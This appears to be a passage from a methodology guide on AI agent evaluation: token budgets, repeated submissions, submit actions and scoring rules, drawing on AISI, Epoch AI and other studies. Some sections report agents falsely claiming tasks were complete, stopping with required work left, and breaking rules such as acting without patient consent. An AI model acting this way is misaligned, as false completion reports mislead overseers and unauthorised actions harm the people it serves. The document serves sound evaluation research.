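| FrontierMath | Solve the public problems | 12 | 10 million |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions, without multiple choice | 100 | 5 million |
| HealthBench Hard | Respond to medical conversations, graded on physicians' criteria | 100 | 10 million |
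| Cyber CTFs | Find hidden flags in computer systems | 71 | 50 million |
| The Last Ones | Attack a simulated company network in 32 steps | 1 | 100 million |

The first five benchmarks ran on one ReAct-style scaffold in Inspect. Models had a command line and Python for the first three, and no tools for Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench. The limits covered input, output and reasoning tokens. When a conversation passed 130,000 tokens, the harness compacted it into a summary.

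Each model ran five times on each task in each of two conditions. In one, the harness reported whether each submission was correct. In the other, it confirmed only that it had saved the answer. In both conditions, the model could submit again, up to 999 times. A second language model ended the run if it classified three or more consecutive submissions as having the same meaning. A larger budget in this study therefore allows more submissions as well as more work on each one. Resubmission raised scores on all five main benchmarks.

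### The success curve

McFadyen and colleagues report results as a curve that shows the average score reached by each point in the budget. For run i, let sᵢ be the best score of any submission, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens the model had used when it first reached that score. The curve for a single run is

Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The benchmark's curve S(t) is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all runs. Suppose a model makes four runs, each with a limit of 10 million tokens. Three runs find the answer, after 400,000, 3 million and 8 million tokens, and the fourth never does. Then S(t) is 25% at 1 million tokens, 50% at 5 million and 75% at 10 million.

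This curve can't fall, because a model keeps the credit for a correct answer even if it later submits a wrong one. McFadyen and colleagues checked how much this matters by counting only the first or last submission in the runs without feedback. Solve rates dropped on most benchmarks, and dropped most on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. They didn't drop on SWE-Bench Pro, where models kept their correct answers.

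The curve may also understate scores at small budgets and so overstate what the extra tokens add. S(t) at 1 million tokens measures how far a run with a 10-million-token limit had got after its first million. A model with a real limit of 1 million tokens and a forced submission, as in Epoch AI's FrontierMath harness, might have submitted its best guess by then.

### The gains from usual to larger budgets

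To measure the gain, McFadyen and colleagues needed to know what token budget evaluators usually allow, but 42 of the 61 sources they checked gave no token limit. TerminalBench limits time and SWE-Bench Pro limits turns, so they used their own runs to estimate how many tokens a model would have used by the time it reached those limits. The estimates range from 932,000 to 7.3 million tokens for TerminalBench and from 473,000 to 16 million for SWE-Bench Pro. The gains below are measured from the upper end of each range.

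| Benchmark | Usual budget | Larger budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | +11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | +11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | +1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | +0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | +0.3 | 0.1 |

The last column, calculated from the study's figures, divides each gain by log₁₀(larger budget ÷ usual budget). By this measure, TerminalBench gained almost as much as FrontierMath, because its small gain came from a budget only 1.4 times as large. HealthBench is the clearest case of more tokens not helping, since a budget 625 times as large added a third of a point.

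The FrontierMath figure is the least certain. Each of the 12 problems is worth 8.3 points, so the average gain of 11.7 points is about one and a half problems. The gains also had a reported spread of 11 points around that average. Since the problems are public, newer models may have seen some of them in training.

On Humanity's Last Exam, scores rose 15.5 points with a larger budget when models received feedback on whether their answers were right, and 8.3 points when they didn't. McFadyen and colleagues removed the multiple-choice questions because an agent could have kept guessing until it chose the right option.

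### Why another AISI figure is so much larger

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* summarized this research for a wider audience. It reports that performance on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 25% when the budget grew from 1 million to 10 million tokens. This increase seems to contradict gains of 1.3 and 0.3 points on the same benchmarks.

The main difference is the starting budget. One million tokens is near the lower end of the usual range for both benchmarks, and at that budget models had yet to solve many of the tasks they could solve with more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues started at 7.3 million and 16 million tokens, when models had already solved most of the tasks they were going to solve. For SWE-Bench Pro, the two comparisons don't overlap, since one ends at 10 million tokens and the other begins at 16 million.

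The summary's percentages also seem to be relative increases, not percentage points. It lists a rise of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam between 1 million and 5 million tokens, but the study's total gain from 64,000 to 5 million tokens was 11.9 points. Because the curve never falls, the gain over part of that range can't exceed the total. Models averaged about 42% at the largest budget, so a relative rise of 22% would be between 7 and 8 points, which is consistent with that total. On the software benchmarks, where the final averages were about 66%, a relative rise of 25% would be roughly 13 points.

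### Where the curves flatten

McFadyen and colleagues treat a score curve as flat if it is rising by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in tokens at the end of the tested range. By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on the cyber CTFs at 50 million. On HealthBench, the curves for all six models flattened before 16,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, the curves for the two oldest models flattened early, while most of the newer models kept improving. On Humanity's Last Exam without feedback, the curves for five of the six models flattened, but only after the usual budget.

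A rise of 0.3 points over the last doubling of the budget is enough for a curve to count as "still improving", which is a low threshold. Each model had 60 runs in each FrontierMath condition, so a single success during that doubling adds 1.7 points and is enough to meet it.

A score that has stopped rising can still rise later if the agent has more time. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 12 or 24 hours for each of 25 tasks that involved speeding up or otherwise improving the software that trains and runs AI models. In 51 of the 150 runs, the agent set a new best score after going at least a quarter of its time without improvement. In one of them, Qwen 3.8 Flash was stuck at 6.05 for almost seven hours before it reached 8.58.

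Agents improved their best score during the second half of the budget in 135 of the 150 runs. The overall leader also changed, from GPT-6 Astra after a quarter of the budget to Claude Opus 5.5 after half. However, these tasks have no maximum score, so an agent can nearly always gain a little more. Of the 51 late improvements, 22 were no larger than 1%. Incremental progress of this kind would earn no credit on a mathematics problem with a single right answer.

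Other studies disagree about whether plateaus are normal. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* covers seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Their performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the researchers saw no plateau. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that performance stopped rising past a certain number of tokens in every release period examined.

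The results probably differ partly because the tasks differ. AISI argues that more compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack, and helps little when feedback is weak or missing. This fits the contrast between the cyber tests and HealthBench, but it doesn't explain Humanity's Last Exam, where models gained 8 points without tools or feedback.

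### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher because it solves harder tasks, because it solves the same tasks more consistently, or because it needs fewer tokens and so finishes more of them within the budget. McFadyen and colleagues separate these effects:

- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. A single success doesn't count because it may be luck.
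- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks within a model's reach.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens a model needs to solve those tasks.

The study estimated how each measure changed with a model's release date. The table gives the estimated difference between the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty. The token savings are converted from the study's logarithmic scale.

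| Benchmark | Reach | Reliability | Output tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63 points | +61 points | No clear change |
| Cyber CTFs | +49 points | +22 points | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +25 points | +15 points | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 points | +22 points | No clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 points | No clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 points | +10 points | −19% |

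Newer models could solve more tasks on every benchmark and became more reliable on all but HealthBench. Efficiency improved less consistently, with token savings on only four benchmarks. Newer models also solve harder tasks, which may take more tokens and could distort the comparison. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only the tasks that every model could solve, and the savings remained on all four benchmarks.

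A fixed budget can hide a newer model's ability to solve longer tasks. Suppose a task takes at least 5 million tokens, and only the newer of two models can solve it. With a limit of 1 million tokens, both fail and look equally weak. Raising the limit far enough improves only the newer model's score.

A small budget can exaggerate a newer model's progress if that model is more efficient. A model that needs a quarter as many tokens has its greatest advantage when the budget is tight, and a larger budget lets the older model catch up on the easier tasks. Whether a small budget understates or exaggerates progress therefore depends on the mix of tasks.

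In the study's data, reach usually mattered more. On the cyber CTFs, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, once newer models had started to solve tasks, they gained clearly more from each tenfold increase in tokens than older ones did. The other three benchmarks showed little or no such trend. An earlier report from the UK AI Security Institute describes a similar change in cybersecurity. Many models used to plateau quickly because they lost track of their progress or couldn't recover from mistakes, but since November 2025 the leading ones have made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size.

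AISI notes that even with large budgets, newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

A fixed budget cuts off some tasks before others. AISI compared the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it, for 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. The relationship roughly follows a power law,

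tokens ≈ C × (human time)^α,

with α between 0.7 and 1.0. If a task takes a person twice as long, the agent needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. Using the cheapest successful run for each task makes it less likely that the pattern only reflects wasteful agents.

AISI also gives rough estimates of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for a one-hour task and billions for a week of work. These rise faster than the formula allows. Even with α = 1, a one-hour task should need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task, or 300,000 if the one-minute task needs 5,000. AISI had not yet published the detailed analysis, so the formula is more reliable for showing that longer tasks need more tokens than for estimating how many. The result also covers only two fields, and individual tasks vary widely around the trend.

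The Last Ones is an extreme case. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens could have concluded that no model was able to complete the attack.

Time horizons, which express a model's ability as the length of task it can complete with a given probability, also depend on the token budget. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) includes the budget when it explains how to interpret a horizon. It says that with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on cyber tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. For the strongest models in AISI's later analysis, the 80% horizon on cyber tasks was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from around 40 minutes to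 around 4 hours.

A larger budget also makes progress appear faster. AISI previously estimated, using 2.5 million tokens per task, that the horizon of leading models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. For models from the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives doubling times of 40–50 days at the larger budget and 67–91 days at the smaller one.

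The trend in scores from older to newer models becomes steeper with a larger token budget because the newest models gain the most from it. An evaluator who tested old models with small budgets and new ones with large budgets would exaggerate the progress between them.

### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator with 10 million tokens can spend them on one long run or on ten runs of 1 million each. The usual measure for several runs is pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k independent attempts. If n runs of a task include c successes, the standard estimate of pass@k for that task is

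1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction is the probability that k randomly chosen runs are all failures.

How much repeated attempts help depends on how the successes are spread across tasks. Suppose a model solves 30% of tasks on average. If it has a 30% chance on every task, it will solve about 97% of them within ten attempts. If it always solves the same 30% of tasks and never solves the rest, it will still solve only 30% after ten attempts.

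McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short ones, each with a tenth of the total budget. The last column gives the approximate total budget at which the ten short runs began to do better.

| Benchmark | Total budget | One long run | Ten short runs | Short runs overtake at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% | 219,000 |
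| TerminalBench | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
| FrontierMath | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |

Fresh starts helped most on question-answering tests, where one attempt needs few tokens. On the other three benchmarks, an agent has to explore files or run experiments before it can make progress, so short runs may end too early. The advantage of short runs was also smaller for newer models. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did better with one long run.

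The comparison favors short runs partly because it matched token budgets, while actual token use often differed. Almost all runs without feedback on Humanity's Last Exam ended because the model kept repeating an answer, and only 1.9% used up their tokens. Ten runs that can each stop early may therefore use far more tokens in total than one.

Grading errors probably also inflated the 28-point gain from repetition on HealthBench. McFadyen and colleagues counted a response as successful if a language model scored it above 0.38, the median. Compared with the consensus of two stronger graders, that model scored 17% of responses more than 0.2 too high and 18% more than 0.2 too low. Ten runs count as a success if any one of them scores above the threshold, so an upward error in one run isn't offset by a downward error in another. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out, but that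 holds for an average, not for the best of ten runs.

Splitting a large token budget into a few long sessions may work better than using it all in one session or dividing it among many short ones. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rates solutions with Elo, the chess rating system, and tracks how the rating changes as an agent uses tokens. After the first few compactions, agents improved no faster than they would have by starting over repeatedly and keeping the best result. On one packing puzzle with a budget of 100 million tokens, three long sessions beat a single session by 264 Elo points and ten short ones by 355. On the usual Elo scale, a 264-point lead means winning about 82% of comparisons. This was only one task, but it suggests that compaction eventually hurts an agent more than continuing helps it.

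### Thirty-two attempts with GPT-5

In October 2025, Epoch AI tested the value of repeated attempts by making 32 runs of GPT-5 on the private FrontierMath problems in Tiers 1–3. Each run had its own budget of 1 million tokens, so the total token budget grew with the number of runs. For the same purpose, Epoch AI also used 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had carried out.

| Runs | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
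|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | – |

Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. For GPT-5, the gain fell from 5.4 points for the second run to 1.5 points for the last 16. Epoch AI guessed that the curve would level off below 50%. As a check, it gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and every attempt failed.

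That rules out the idea that many of the unsolved problems needed only a few dozen more tries, but it doesn't prove the problems were impossible for GPT-5. If a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds once in 1,024 attempts on average and needs about 709 attempts for an even chance of one success.

Across all the models and runs Epoch AI had collected, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once, and Epoch AI estimated that more runs would still leave this below 70%. Claude Fable 5 later scored 87%, well above what the older models seemed able to reach through repetition. A bug had caused GPT-5 to run at medium instead of high reasoning effort, which may have lowered the highest score it could reach through repetition by a few points.

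### More money for the Erdős problems

FrontierMath Erdős limits each run on an unsolved mathematics problem to $300 and 72 hours of working time. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems within these limits, at costs of $218 and $247. All of its other runs reached the spending limit before the time limit, without producing a verified proof.

OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time, so the harness calculated spending with an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that the failed runs actually cost $545–572 each. The mistake nearly doubled the effective budget, which yielded one more solution, a disproof of problem 1 that cost $405. They excluded it from the score.

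Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also describes further attempts with Astra, many with larger budgets or a different agent setup. Counting every attempt, Astra solved five problems:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

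Astra could solve the two problems in the official score every time. The other three it solved needed more money, more attempts or both. Extra spending did not help with most of the remaining problems. Astra made 172 attempts at 56 of them without solving any.

The cost per solved problem also rose quickly. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000 by the intended limits, or about $10,000 per solved problem. All attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 for each of the five problems solved. Because Epoch AI varied the agent setup and the number of attempts as well as the budget, these figures don't isolate the effect of the budget.

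By October 29, 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems (25%), according to the benchmark page of Adamczewski and Bloom's project. Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. So a score of 3% was far below what could be achieved within two months, but this doesn't show that Astra would have found those proofs with a larger budget.

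### Is a low score only a lower bound?

AISI argues that if a model's score is still rising as the budget grows when the test stops, that score is a lower bound on what the model can do. This is right for a model whose runs were cut off while making progress. It is less useful as a general rule, because a lower bound can be close to the true value and many failures have nothing to do with the budget.

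In the study, some runs with feedback never found a correct answer. Of these, 39% on TerminalBench ended because they ran out of tokens, compared with 14% on FrontierMath, 8% on Humanity's Last Exam and 1% on SWE-Bench Pro. Nearly all the rest ended because the model kept submitting the same wrong answer. More tokens alone would not have helped those runs, although a different prompt or a fresh start might have.

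More reasoning can also lower scores. McFadyen and colleagues limited reasoning to 16,000 tokens per call because accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam reportedly peaks there. They also cite earlier research in which longer runs lowered performance. Their own curves can't show such a decline because they are based on the best submission. On HealthBench, models tended to make good answers worse, so someone who used the last response would have got a worse answer than the curve suggests.

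A high-budget score isn't always a lower bound on what a user would get, because it may include successes that depended on learning which of many answers was right. A programmer who can run tests or a mathematician who can check a proof in Lean can learn this too, but a doctor with ten different answers to a medical question has no such check.

A more basic objection is that testing with unlimited spending doesn't measure what a model can do at a price worth paying, which is what an employer wants to know. On SWE-Bench Pro, another 14 million tokens per task raised the score by a third of a point. But a government agency worried about cyberattacks has reason to ask what a well-funded group could achieve. McFadyen and colleagues accept both uses, pointing out that the low end of the curve shows what people with few resources could do and the high end shows what wealthier ones could.

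Even AISI's most expensive cyber run cost under $60, far less than an expert would charge for the 14 hours of work that 50 million tokens can now replace. As tokens become cheaper, many more people can afford results that were once limited to well-funded laboratories.

AISI is therefore trying to define a "minimum informative budget" for each test by raising the limit until a model stops solving new tasks. This would distinguish weak models from models that ran out of tokens, without requiring an unlimited budget. However, it is hard to tell when a model has stopped improving. Hu and colleagues' agents often went a quarter of their allotted time without progress and then improved, so ending the test at the first flat stretch would have missed those gains.

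## Why make the model submit its answer through a separate action?

A submit action gives the harness a clear signal that the model has decided to stop. Without one, the usual signal is a reply with no tool call, which is ambiguous. The model may have finished, forgotten to make a call it had announced, or stopped to ask a question that nobody will answer. A harness that ends the run in all these cases will grade unfinished work as final.

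*The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) surveyed 17 widely used agent frameworks and found that 13 end a run on a signal from the model. Six of the 13 stop after a reply without a tool call, three give the model a dedicated tool for finishing, and two look for a set phrase in its text. The documentation for the other two doesn't specify the signal.

Logs can be ambiguous in the same way. OpenHands, a framework for coding agents, marks a run as "finished" when the model replies with text and no tool call, although it has a separate status for stuck agents. Wang and colleagues also tested eight models on 12 scenarios. When the harness treated a reply without a tool call as the end of the agent's work, 45.5% of runs stalled because the agent wrote a message when it should have acted. These scenarios included a simulated user, so a text reply was sometimes appropriate, and the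 rate may differ in benchmarks where the agent works alone.

### Inspect's submit tool

Inspect's standard agent, `react()`, has a `submit()` tool, and its default instructions tell the model to call it once it has completed the task and has an answer. The reminder that follows a reply without a tool call asks the model to proceed using its "best judgement", or to submit if it believes it has finished. An evaluator can change this behavior through three settings:

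| Setting | Default | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| `submit` | The model must call `submit()` to finish | Customize the tool or turn it off |
| `on_continue` | A reminder after any reply without a tool call | A different message, or a function that decides after each turn whether to continue |
| `attempts` | One submission | Several submissions, each scored during the run |

If the evaluator turns the submit tool off, the run ends by default at the first reply without a tool call, so the original ambiguity returns. This can still be reasonable for a conversation, where a text reply is the normal result.

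Inspect calls a custom `on_continue` function on every turn and sends the model any message the function returns, even if the model has just called a tool. An evaluator who overlooks this could urge the model to submit after every calculation.

When Inspect's `attempts` setting is 3, the task's scorer runs on each submission and the model can try again if the answer is wrong, up to three submissions in total. The model therefore learns that its earlier answers were incorrect, which it would not know in three independent runs. The UK AI Security Institute argues that repeated attempts are often realistic, since an engineer may try several fixes for a bug and run tests after each one.

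### What else the action does

A submit action gives the answer a fixed place and format, such as the Python function used in FrontierMath. The harness can check the format immediately and let the model correct a mistake while it still has tokens left.

A separate submit action also lets the model explore possible answers before committing to one. On a hard problem, it may write down five conjectures and reject four of them, and the harness grades only the answer the model submits.

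A harness can also require a submission before the budget runs out, as FrontierMath's does. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) has 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient get care by contacting insurers, clinics and suppliers. Its rule is simpler: after 150 actions, the harness blocks all further work on the case but still lets the agent call `finish` once.

Finally, a separate submit action lets evaluators distinguish a wrong answer from no answer. Both may earn 0 points, but a model that ran out of steps may need a larger budget and one that gave up may need a different prompt, while a model that confidently submitted a wrong answer may need neither.

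Evaluators don't always use the same words for these outcomes. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) separately lists tasks with no answer, tasks with an incomplete final answer and "early stops". An early stop there means the agent reached its limit of 30 steps, which happened 24 times with one agent and 28 times with another. In most other studies, stopping early means the agent quit before it had to.

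### Tests that need no stated answer

Some tasks have no answer to submit because the result is a changed file, database or machine. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, the scorer runs tests on the software the agent modified.

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark developed at OpenAI, applies this approach to research. It requires agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each agent must leave a code repository containing a script called `reproduce.sh`. The harness copies the repository to a fresh machine and runs the script, and a language model grades the outcome against a detailed rubric. An agent can't get credit just by claiming to have reproduced a result. If the script is missing, the agent scores zero on every criterion that depends on running the code, but it can still earn points for the code itself.

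When a harness grades the final state of the files, work finished before the run reaches its limit still counts, even if the agent never submitted. The agent still needs a way to end the run, so the submit action contains no answer and only makes the harness stop the run and start grading. The agent can still submit too soon.

The final state also doesn't show how the agent reached it. In BABA-Bench, the harness checks each action for permission and evidence when the agent takes it. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs, but in 254 of those runs they broke at least one rule, for example by acting without the patient's consent. An evaluator who checked only the outcome would have counted all 921 as successes.

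### Stopping too early

A submit action shows that the model chose to stop, but the model may have stopped too early. In BABA-Bench, 1,053 runs failed to reach every required outcome. Of these, 744 (71%) ended because the agent called `finish` while required work remained, so a larger action budget would not have helped them. Only 219 reached the action limit.

Wang and colleagues describe a similar case from τ²-bench, a benchmark that includes telephone and internet support tasks. The agent had to restore a connection speed of at least 200 megabits per second. It measured 27.5, then called `done()`, and the harness ended the run.

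In an example from *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), Qwen3.7-Max stopped after four turns and about 65 seconds. It had written a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but no experiment code. It ended by replying that it was ready for the next instruction, and it scored 0. Because this was an ordinary reply, a message telling the model to continue might have worked. Such a message would not have helped in the τ²-bench case, where the model had explicitly declared that it was done.

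An agent can falsely report success when it is still far from finishing the task. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) examines embodied agents, which have to move through an environment and handle objects. For ten models, between 65% and 88% of false success reports came when the agent had made no measurable progress. Correct reports usually came within two steps of reaching the goal.

The harness can also make a model more likely to stop early. In a scripted test with nine models, Wang and colleagues removed a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False claims that the task was complete rose from 6.2% to 64.4%, although the task was no closer to completion. The experiment made both changes together, so it doesn't show how much the missing tool contributed. Still, an evaluator who finds many early submissions should check whether the agent had what it needed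 to continue.

One remedy is to let an agent stop only when it has evidence that it has finished. *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026) tests such a rule on 22 groups of runs, some starting with complete evidence and others with incomplete evidence. When the evidence was incomplete, the agent stopped prematurely in 0 of 66 runs with the rule and in 40 of 66 with the comparison controller. The improvement had a drawback, and a strict rule can also keep an agent working when it already has enough evidence.

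Requiring evidence may not stop an agent from submitting incomplete work, because the agent can document everything it did without noticing what it missed. BABA-Bench's `finish` action requires a final report that links each claim to evidence, yet most of the benchmark's incomplete runs still ended through that action.

### PaperBench's two agents

PaperBench allows a more direct comparison, because Starace and colleagues tested some models both with and without the ability to stop early. Their standard agent, BasicAgent, was based on an Inspect agent and ran until the model ended the run or reached a 12-hour limit. In the logs they read, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet frequently finished early, claiming either to have completed the replication or to have met a problem it couldn't solve.

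The second agent, IterativeAgent, could not end the task before the available time ran out. Its prompts also encouraged the model to work on one small piece at a time.

| Model | BasicAgent: could stop early | IterativeAgent: could not | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% | +5.9 |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% | +11.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% | −4.9 |

Switching from BasicAgent to IterativeAgent reversed the ranking of the two best models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was almost 8 points ahead of o1 with BasicAgent and more than 8 points behind it with IterativeAgent.

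These figures don't isolate the effect of early stopping, because the prompts changed too. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rarely stopped early, so its loss probably came from the new prompts. Starace and colleagues suspect it might have beaten o1 if they had prevented early stopping without changing the other prompts. For o1 and o3-mini, either change could explain much of the gain.

Forcing a model to continue also helps little once it has stopped making progress. When Starace and colleagues extended o1's time limit from 12 to 36 hours, its score rose only from 24.4% to 26.0%. In a comparison with human researchers on four of the papers, o1 made most of its progress in the first hour.

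Early finishing was also the main way that runs ended incomplete in BABA-Bench, whose results include much newer models, such as Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Newer models may still be better than these three old ones at judging when to stop.

### Never submitting, or submitting a guess

A model can also fail to stop. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) uses the term "termination miss" for an agent that has already produced its final answer but keeps reasoning or calling tools. If the harness requires a submit action, such a model may find the right answer but get no credit because it never submits it.

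Newer models may be more likely to be too cautious. Wang and colleagues asked models to label each message to a simulated customer with the current stage of the task. After the researchers removed extra formatting that their strict grading program rejected, GPT-6 Astra's labels were correct 100% of the time midway through a task but only 48.1% of the time after it had completed the task, when it tended to report the task as unfinished. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed a similar pattern. These were progress reports, not submissions, and some models may have been waiting for the customer to confirm that the problem was solved. A model with the same habit in a benchmark could waste part of its budget checking a correct answer.

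The model may also omit the required signal. In Wang and colleagues' test with eight models, one version of the harness relied on a tag at the end of the model's text. This version ended 22.7% of runs because the tag was missing and 1.6% because the model had declared completion too soon. Its task completion rate was 13 percentage points lower than that of a version that ended the run when the model replied without a tool call. The two versions also had different instructions, so the tag may not be the only cause. An explicit signal is useful mainly when the harness sends a reminder if the model omits it, as Inspect does.

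Forced submission deals with endless checking, but it encourages guesses when, as on FrontierMath, a wrong answer costs no more than a missing one. A penalty for wrong answers would change this. If a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and the model is right with probability p, guessing earns p − (1 − p)c points on average. This is positive only if

p > c/(1 + c).

A 1-point penalty for a wrong answer would make guessing worthwhile only when the model is right more than half the time. But the score would then also depend on how well the model estimates its chance of being right.

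### What happens when the model can submit again

In the study by McFadyen and colleagues, the gains from resubmission varied widely between benchmarks. After each submission that didn't end the run, the harness prompted the model to consider whether its approach was likely correct, then either refine the answer or try something substantially different.

The gains below are increases from the first submission's score to the best score of any later submission. In the runs with oracle feedback, the harness told the model whether its answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points the answer had earned.

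| Benchmark | Average gain in points | Without feedback | With oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +6.4 | +5.3 | +7.5 |
| TerminalBench | +10.4 | +8.4 | +12.4 |
| HealthBench | +14.2 | +12.7 | +15.7 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +14.4 | +12.7 | +16.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +17.3 | +9.3 | +25.2 |

On FrontierMath, the average gain was less than one problem out of 12. The effect of feedback was clearest on Humanity's Last Exam. The reported gains imply that models started at about 24% in both conditions, then reached about 33% without feedback and 50% with it. SWE-Bench Pro was the only other benchmark where feedback led to a statistically significant improvement.

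The number of useful attempts also varied. Models achieved 90% of the gain within three submissions on FrontierMath and HealthBench, but needed 12 or 13 on Humanity's Last Exam. On TerminalBench, they needed five submissions with feedback and 14 without, perhaps because feedback helped them decide when to change their approach.

Feedback seems to help mostly by keeping models from settling on a wrong answer. It did not reliably reduce the number of submissions in successful runs. On Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro, successful runs with feedback took slightly more submissions, which makes sense if the model would otherwise have given up in some of them.

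Newer models tended to gain less from resubmission on Humanity's Last Exam and TerminalBench, probably because they solved more tasks on the first attempt. This trend is tentative because it is based on only six models.

### First, last or best submission

When a model can submit several answers, the evaluator has to decide which one counts. In this invented example, four runs produce very different scores depending on the rule:

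| Run | Submissions in order | First | Last | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wrong, right, wrong | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B | Right, wrong | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | Wrong, wrong, right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | Wrong, wrong, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score | | 25% | 25% | 75% |

Scoring the first submission measures the answer the model gives without being asked to reconsider. Scoring the last measures what a user would get if the model revised its work and the user accepted the final version. Scoring the best measures whether any submission was correct, so it shows what a user could get if they could always pick the best one.

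Scoring the first, last or best answer can produce the same result. If a run allows only one submission, as on FrontierMath in Epoch AI's harness, the three are the same answer. If answers are scored only as right or wrong and the harness ends a run as soon as the model is right, scoring the last answer gives the same result as scoring the best.

The scores for the first, last and best submissions diverge when the model keeps submitting without knowing whether it is right. McFadyen and colleagues credited the best submission, but they acknowledge that the first or last is arguably closer to real use. The continuation message, which prompted the model to reconsider even after a good answer, may help explain why models often made good answers worse on HealthBench. A model with no way to check its work could easily take the message as a hint that something was wrong.

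A model might be able to choose among its own answers. In a small pilot, McFadyen and colleagues found that using a language model as the selector could recover much of the lost score on some benchmarks. The selector would be part of the system being tested, and its tokens would count toward the budget.

Scoring a model on its best submission also makes guessing more effective, even when the model gets no feedback and the questions aren't multiple choice. If ten different guesses each have a 1% chance of being right, at least one will be right about 10% of the time.

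### When several attempts are fair

Allowing several attempts is fair when the person or system using the model could also find out whether an attempt worked. Programmers can run tests, mathematicians can check proofs in Lean, and attackers can see whether a password opens an account. A valid proof is still valid if 20 earlier versions failed. In these cases, a model that is allowed only one attempt lacks feedback it would have in practice.

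Oracle feedback on Humanity's Last Exam relies on the answer key. Someone who needs an expert-level question answered doesn't have a key, so they can't tell the model to try again until it gets the answer right. The 25-point gain with oracle feedback is therefore weak evidence of how useful the model would be to them. Even the 9-point gain without feedback depends on someone picking out the right submission.

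Software tests fall between these cases. The scorer may run hidden tests that the programmer wouldn't have, covering behavior that the project's existing tests miss. An agent gets realistic feedback from running the available tests, but the results of the hidden tests would give it information that a programmer wouldn't have. On SWE-Bench Pro, models gained 13 points from resubmission without oracle feedback and about 3 more with it. The additional gain may be small because the models could already run code and check much of their work.

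Oracle feedback can still be useful in research on a model's limits, since it shows whether the model can find the answer after being told its first answer was wrong. But the resulting score isn't comparable with one from a single submission, and readers often can't tell which kind a source reports. Of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues checked, 28 didn't state how many submissions a run allowed.

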